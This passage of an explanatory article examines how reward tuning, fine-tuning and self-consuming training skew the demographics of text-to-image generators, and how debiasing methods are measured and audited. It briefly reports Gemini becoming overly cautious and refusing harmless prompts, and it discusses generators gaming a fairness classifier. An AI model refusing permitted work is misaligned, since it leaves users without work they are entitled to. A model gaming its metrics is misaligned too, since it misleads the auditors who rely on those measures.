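| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 |

With HPSv2.1 alone as the reward, both methods made the faces more alike, even though the prompts described different people. Adding CLIP, which favours pictures that fit the prompt, prevented this, but style coverage still fell. These problems did not show in the HPSv2.1 score, which rose from 0.310 to over 0.36 with either method, while accuracy on a separate test of prompt-following dropped from 66% to 52%.

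The likeness score doesn't show which kinds of people the generator stopped drawing. A generator that drew only one man and one woman, each half the time, would have perfect gender balance and almost no variety. One that drew a thousand different men would be varied but include no women. An audit of fine-tuning therefore needs to measure both each group's share of the images and the variety within each group.

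Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to biases in the reward model, while Jena and colleagues argue that it would happen with any reward. Both can be right, because maximising a score narrows the output and the reward model's preferences determine what remains. In the formula, $\beta$ controls how far a share moves and the reward gap controls the direction. To support their explanation, Chen and colleagues kept HPSv2.1 but shifted the prompt's vector inside it to offset its bias towards glossy pictures. A generator tuned with this corrected reward produced more varied faces than the original FLUX, with a likeness score of 0.251. However, the training procedure was also different, so the comparison with the other two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

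### Fine-tuning on chosen images

Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary training on a set of captioned images, with no reward, so the result depends mainly on how the developer chose the images.

Hobbyists and companies have published tens of thousands of fine-tuned generators. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. Readers could easily mistake the results for a survey of gender and racial bias, but the study measures something else. The researchers asked each model for pictures of 100 random objects, three of each, and had software describe the results. From these descriptions and an image classifier they calculated three numbers:

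- **Distribution, $B$:** how evenly the objects that nobody asked for are spread over different kinds. A low value means that the same few extras keep turning up.
- **Mismatch, $H$:** one minus the overlap between the requested and the detected objects. If the prompt asks for an apple on a table and the picture shows an apple, a table and a bowl, the overlap is two out of three and $H$ is 0.33.
- **Miss rate, $M$:** the share of pictures in which the classifier can't find the requested object.

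The combined score is $-[\ln B + \ln(1-H) + \ln(1-M)]$, and a higher value counts as more biased.

| Type of model | Mismatch | Miss rate | Combined score | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 0.52 | 0.2% | −1.60 | 0.31 |
| Photo realism | 0.54 | 0.04% | −1.59 | 0.29 |
| Art | 0.62 | 5.4% | −1.16 | 0.79 |
| Animation and anime | 0.60 | 8.3% | −1.15 | 1.13 |

Models fine-tuned for art or anime depart further from the prompt, often because they draw the same character or style whatever the user asks for. A few extreme cases strongly affect the averages. For example, one anime model failed to produce the requested object in 79% of its images. Vice and colleagues reasonably describe social biases as one part of a model's general bias, but a low general bias score doesn't show that a model is fair, because a photorealistic model could draw apples perfectly and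 still depict every chief executive as a white man.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either, because it compares types of model rather than each model with the one it came from. The types also mix tuned and untuned models. SDXL's base model, for instance, counts as "photo realism". SDXL and SDXL-Turbo, which was derived from it, allow a rough before-and-after comparison. SDXL scored −1.45 and SDXL-Turbo −1.29, which is slightly worse, but the two models ran with different samplers and at different resolutions.

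A better test for gender would be to compare the share of women in the pictures that Girrbach and colleagues generated with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, because most of the training between those versions used images with high aesthetic scores.

### Training on a generator's own images

Some developers generate many pictures with a model, keep those that people prefer or a reward model scores highly, and train the generator on them. Repeating this amounts to preference tuning, even if the training formula contains no reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a result of this kind, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) identifies bias amplification as the resulting risk.

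A small calculation shows how the effect builds up. Say the generator makes two pictures per prompt, someone keeps the better one, and the next version learns the resulting mix exactly. If women are a share $P$ of the pictures and win a fraction $w$ of the comparisons with men, their next share is

$$P' = P^2 + 2P(1-P)\,w.$$

The first term covers pairs in which both pictures show women. If women appear in 30% of the pictures at the start and win 45% of the mixed pairs, one round lowers their share only slightly, to 27.9%. After ten rounds it is about 13%, even though the preference is small in every round.

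Adding real photographs to each round limits the drift. If half of the training images are real and 30% of those show women, the share of women settles at about 28%. If only a tenth are real, it settles at about 17%.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same pattern in an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Airplanes were the preferred class, and the generator drew more of them with each round of retraining. Mixing in real pictures brought the class proportions closer to those in the real data, but a small amount was not enough when someone deliberately manipulated the choices.

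These experiments counted airplanes and other objects, not people, and assumed that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* studies preferences that shift in response to the pictures people see, and finds that this can change where the process settles. Real photographs help in that case too, but they pull a generator towards their own mix of people. If 30% of the photographs show women, they can restore women's share to at most 30%.

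## Reducing bias and checking that it worked

Some remedies address the cause of a skew. OpenAI's reweighting, for example, counteracted the skew that its content filter had introduced into the training data. Other remedies push the output towards chosen proportions whatever the cause, but they require software to label the images and someone to decide what the proportions should be.

| Likely cause | Remedy | What it takes |
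|---|---|---|
| Skewed pretraining data | Balance or reweight the data | Labels or a reference set, and a new training run |
| Associations in the text encoder | Train the encoder on balanced data, or fine-tune it | A large training run, or days on several processors |
| Skewed reward model | Correct the votes or scores, or add a reward with the opposite preference | A new round of tuning |
| Guidance | Lower the scale or shift the null prompt | Different settings for different prompts |
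| Unknown or mixed | Fine-tune towards target shares, edit internal features or guide each batch | A classifier and a target |

### Balancing the training data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained over 150 CLIP models to find out how much balanced data helps. They distinguish representation bias, a difference in how often groups appear overall, from association bias, a difference in how often an occupation appears with each group.

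Their algorithm gives every training example a weight $q$. Suppose each example shows one person. Let $s$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let $y$ be 1 if the person is a pilot, and let $\pi$ be the target share of women. The weights must bring two averages close to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y].$$

The first average is zero when women's weighted share of all the people is $\pi$, and the second is zero when their weighted share of the pilots is also $\pi$. In practice, the researchers used the weights to choose which examples to drop, about 10% of the total.

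Representation bias in CLIP was measured by checking whether the model matched 8,000 general photographs more strongly to "man" or "woman". Training on balanced data reduced this bias, and the data used last had by far the most influence, even if it made up only a tenth of training. Association bias changed more slowly and depended on the total time spent training on balanced data, regardless of whether that came first or last. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct a model's default gender while leaving most of its occupational stereotypes in place.

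Training on balanced data from the start didn't remove the stereotypes either. The researchers gave SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, a picture of a man and one of a woman and tested which it matched to a given occupation. For the occupation with the largest gap, the model trained on the original data matched the same gender about 69% of the time on one set of faces, compared with about 65% for the model trained on balanced data.

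Indirect links may explain part of the remaining bias. For example, welders may be linked to helmets, and helmets to men. The researchers tried removing the links between gender and such intermediate objects, called proxies, including computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

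Balancing also removed some pictures of people. The CLIP models became better at classifying objects but worse at matching photographs to captions. With SigLIP and more carefully filtered data, both abilities improved slightly. All of these models are encoders, so the experiments don't show how much a generator's pictures would change.

An older method for diffusion models needs no gender labels, only a small reference set with the desired mix of people. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, start from the weighting OpenAI used, $d/(1-d)$, where $d$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image comes from the reference set. But with few reference images, the classifier becomes overconfident. In a test on portraits that were 80% female, it gave more than three quarters of the images in the biased set a weight below 0.01, so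 those images would have had almost no effect on training.

Adding noise makes the training and reference sets harder to tell apart and the weights less extreme. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate a separate weight at each noise level and correct the direction in which the network removes noise. They tested this on CelebA, where women without black hair make up 46.5% of the photographs and men with black hair 12.4%. Ordinary training produced shares of 42.8% and 14.2%. Their method, using a reference set a twentieth the size of CelebA, produced 31.0% and 21.1%, much closer to the 25% each of the four groups would have in an even mix. A text-to-image model would need a reference set with the right mix for every occupation, which would be much harder to collect.

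### Fine-tuning towards chosen shares

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, set the target directly. During training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates 24 pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each shows a woman. The software draws 24 labels at random from the target distribution and assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least total change. Averaging over all possible draws gives each picture $x_i$ a most likely label $y_i$ and a confidence $c_i$ in that label. If $h_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the classifier's probability for the label, the loss is

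$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge C]\,\log h_{y_i}(x_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 20 of the 24 pictures show men, the target is half women and the threshold $C$ is 0.8. The ten pictures that the classifier rates most female get the label "woman". These are the four women and six of the men, so training pushes those six towards looking like women. The ten rated most male keep the label "man". The four in between have no effect on the loss, because a random draw of 24 at the target ratio could easily contain anywhere from ten to fourteen women.

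Other terms in the loss keep the faces realistic and each picture close to what the original model would have drawn from the same noise. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder on 1,000 occupations and tested the result on 50 others. The table gives the average difference between two groups' shares, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuned for | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap between combinations |
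|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 67 | 42 | 21 |
| Gender | 23 | 44 | 20 |
| Race | 74 | 12 | 14 |
| Both together | 16 | 9 | 6 |

A gender gap of 67 points means that the majority gender appeared in about 84% of the pictures on average, and a gap of 16 points means 58%. Fine-tuning for gender alone did not reduce the race gap, and fine-tuning for race alone may have made the gender gap slightly worse. The model tuned for both did less well on 40 captions from the web, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." Its gender gap on those captions was 32 points. Its race gap was 30 points, compared with 39 for the original model.

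Each fine-tuning run took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors. Fine-tuning the denoising network instead of the text encoder reduced the gender gap about as much, but it sometimes damaged skin texture. It also produced some faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but people would assign to the other. A low measured gap can therefore mean that the generator has learned to produce faces that the classifier mislabels.

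### Rewarding the under-represented group

Fair-GRPO, from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, works on newer models and uses the same kind of reinforcement learning as preference tuning. The generator makes $N = 20$ pictures for a prompt, and a classifier counts how many fall into each group. A picture in group $k$, which has $N_k$ pictures, gets the reward

$$r_k = \log\frac{N-N_k}{N_k}.$$

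If the model generates 15 pictures of men and 5 of women, each picture of a woman gets a reward of about +1.1 and each picture of a man gets about −1.1. With ten of each, all the rewards are zero. For attributes with more than two groups, the method subtracts the average reward so that equal shares again give zero. It adds together the rewards for gender, age and race, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Training used six consumer graphics cards.

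The researchers tested the tuned models on neutral prompts and on nine descriptions, such as "successful" and "aggressive". Their overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines diversity on the neutral prompts with a value near the lowest diversity across the nine descriptions. It rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.79 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The individual results are more mixed. The paper gives the evenness of each gender split as an entropy, which converts to these approximate shares for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

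| Person described as | Less common gender, before | Less common gender, after |
|---|---|---|
| (neutral) | 43% | 49% |
| Gentle | 28% | 37% |
| Compassionate | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| Intelligent | 2.5% | 9% |
| Aggressive | 0.5% | 9% |
| Professional | 27% | 21% |
| Successful | 8% | 5.5% |

The neutral prompts are almost exactly balanced by gender, but more than nine in ten "successful" people are still of one gender. The declines for "professional" and "successful" may be due to chance. Most of the published entropies match counts from 150 to 200 pictures per description, not the 1,000 the paper mentions. With so few pictures, the margins of error would be wider than the changes. Racial diversity improved for all nine descriptions, while age diversity fell for five of them. BiasIG likewise found that debiasing had limited effect.

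Chen and colleagues conclude that the model didn't game its reward, because the fairness score rose with the reward during training. That isn't strong evidence, since the same classifier produced both. Shen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for their evaluation, which makes reward gaming easier to detect.

Image quality seems to have stayed about the same. The CLIP score for how well images matched their prompts rose from 0.229 to 0.232, and predicted aesthetic quality hardly changed. The Fréchet inception distance improved from 143 to 135, but the reference photographs came largely from datasets chosen for demographic balance, so generating a more balanced mix of people could improve the distance without making any face more realistic.

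Other researchers are also working on this approach, for example in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026).

### Editing features and guiding batches

Some methods leave the generator's weights alone and intervene while it is making a picture. Distribution guidance, from Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, steers a whole batch towards a target. Choosing a gender for each picture in advance works badly, because some faces already have strongly male or female features by the time the classifier can read them, and forcing those to change distorts them. Instead, a small classifier reads the network's internal state $h$ for every picture, and the software averages its predictions to get the batch's estimated shares $\hat p$. It then adjusts the states to reduce the distance $\mathcal{L}$ from the target shares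 $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\tilde h = h - \gamma\,\nabla_h\,\mathcal{L}(\hat p,\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The pictures closest to the classifier's dividing line change most easily, so the correction mostly affects them. But the average prediction is also 50% if the classifier gives 50% for every face, so the method could meet its target by generating androgynous faces. When a user asks for a single picture, the method can meet the target only with a face that the classifier rates at 50%.

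DiffLens, the method in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes narrower changes. Its sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal state into features. DiffLens then raises each feature gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the effect on a classifier's prediction of an attribute such as "male". It repeats this for 1,000 generated pictures per attribute and selects the features with the largest totals. During generation, it multiplies those features by a chosen number or adds a constant to them, then converts the result back into the network's internal state.

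The researchers compared these methods on Stable Diffusion with prompts for four occupations. The first three columns give the distance from equal shares, and the last gives the Fréchet inception distance:

| Method | Gender | Age | Race | Image quality (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 127–152 |
| Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161 |
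| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 99–120 |

For gender, scores of 0.564, 0.222 and 0.05 correspond to splits of about 90/10, 66/34 and 54/46. DiffLens did best on gender and age, and fine-tuning did better on race. The paper says fine-tuning struggles with age, but the identical quality scores in all three tests suggest the researchers used a single fine-tuned model, probably the published one for gender and race, which had no age target.

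Distribution guidance did little in HoloFair's tests, raising the overall score from 0.52 to 0.58 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.01 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. With DiffLens, an edit that weakens male features adds women to pictures of both carpenters and nurses, so the two occupations need different settings. Some features also affect more than one attribute. A side pose, for instance, is linked to both age and gender, so changing it to correct one could disturb the other.

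### Which shares to aim for

All these methods need a target for how often each group should appear. The best argument for equal shares is that a neutral prompt gives no reason to prefer one group, and that today's workforce partly reflects past exclusion. Developers using equal shares also don't have to choose a country's statistics, but for race the result depends on the list of categories. Shen and colleagues combine white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one of their four groups, so together they would get 25% of the images. Chen and colleagues use five groups, with white people in one and Middle Eastern and Latino people in another, so the same people would get 40%.

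Matching real-world shares makes pictures more informative. A newspaper article about the shortage of women in engineering would mislead readers if its pictures showed a workforce that was half female. Others can also check the target against an external source. But matching real-world shares makes small groups rare in the pictures. If women are 10% of an occupation, a user who asks for four pictures will see no women about two thirds of the time.

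Unlike a single number, a target based on the user's context can account for a picture's purpose, such as a recruitment campaign or a history lesson. Shen and colleagues argue that equal shares aren't always ideal, and trained one model to draw 75% young people and 25% old. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also leave the target open for this reason. Fair-GRPO could handle other targets if its reward were changed to $\log(N p_k/N_k)$, where $p_k$ is the desired share. If the target is 30% women and 3 of 20 pictures show women, the reward for each of those three is $\log(6/3) \approx 0.69$. However, the software has to infer the context, and many prompts contain too little information for that.

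These targets can be combined. A generator should follow any gender, race, place or period that the prompt states or clearly implies, and use real-world shares when the user asks for a realistic picture of a workforce. For other prompts, equal shares are a reasonable default for gender, but less so for race, because the result depends so much on the categories used. A developer should publish its default so that auditors know what to measure against.

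### How Gemini over-corrected

Google's Gemini applied a general preference for variety to the wrong prompts. In February 2024, Google suspended a feature that let Gemini draw people, three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible for the product, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive".

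Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes Raghavan gave. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far too cautious over time and refused harmless prompts.

The criticism focused on historical accuracy. A request for soldiers of a particular army and century has a factual answer, which a general push for variety can override. According to 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’*, Google said it did not want Gemini to produce inaccurate historical images or to refuse to draw any particular group. Its examples of prompts for a specific type of person included "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog".

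This system could have scored highly on a test that used only neutral prompts, because such a test gives higher scores for variety. Afterwards, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch procedures and "robust evals and red-teaming" (Michigan Public, 2024).

### When the total is balanced and the occupations are not

An average over many prompts can hide both a failed correction and a harmful one. In this invented example, a developer rewards a generator for drawing equal numbers of women and men across four occupations combined, with the same number of pictures for each:

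| Occupation | Women before | Women after | Distance from 50% before | Distance from 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 98% | 40 | 48 |
| Librarian | 70% | 86% | 20 | 36 |
| Carpenter | 10% | 10% | 40 | 40 |
| Pilot | 6% | 6% | 44 | 44 |
| **Average** | **44%** | **50%** | **36** | **42** |

The overall share of women is now exactly 50%, but the generator reached it by drawing even more women in occupations where it already drew mostly women. The average distance from an even split rose by six points. Calculating the reward separately for each prompt, as Fair-GRPO does, prevents this during training. An auditor can detect it by averaging each occupation's distance from an even split instead of averaging the shares.

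In HoloFair's tests, SDXL without any bias correction drew the two genders almost equally often for neutral prompts, but when the prompt described a "poor" person, about 96% of the people it drew were the same gender.

### A checking procedure

An auditor should test the model before and after the correction with the same sampling settings, and label the pictures with software that played no part in the training. A sample labelled by people helps to catch faces that fool the software. The comparison should cover the following:

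1. **Unseen prompts.** Use occupations, descriptions and phrasings that the developer didn't train on, including long captions, and report each prompt separately.
2. **Groups that the correction didn't target.** When Shen and colleagues corrected gender and race, the share of old people fell from 20% to 15%. Adding an age target brought it to 25%.
3. **Combinations of gender and race.** A set of 50 white women and 50 Black men is balanced on gender and on these two racial groups, but contains no Black women. Fair-GRPO's reward can't detect this because it scores each attribute separately. With eight equally common combinations, 100 pictures give a margin of about 6.5 points on each share, so this check needs larger samples.
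4. **Prompts that specify a group.** Ask for "a male nurse", "a Black teacher" and people from particular places and periods. Count how often the model draws someone else or refuses, and compare the counts with those from the original model. Include stereotyped requests as well as counter-stereotyped ones, since an over-corrected model may fail on the former.
5. **Image quality.** Compare fit to the prompt and visible flaws separately for each group, because an average can hide worse faces in the group that the correction added. Test scenes without people too. Chen and colleagues included a park bench after rain and a café.
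6. **Later versions.** Repeat the whole test after any further fine-tuning, even if its purpose has nothing to do with fairness. In the CLIP experiments, switching to the original data for the last tenth of training was enough to bring back most of the representation bias.
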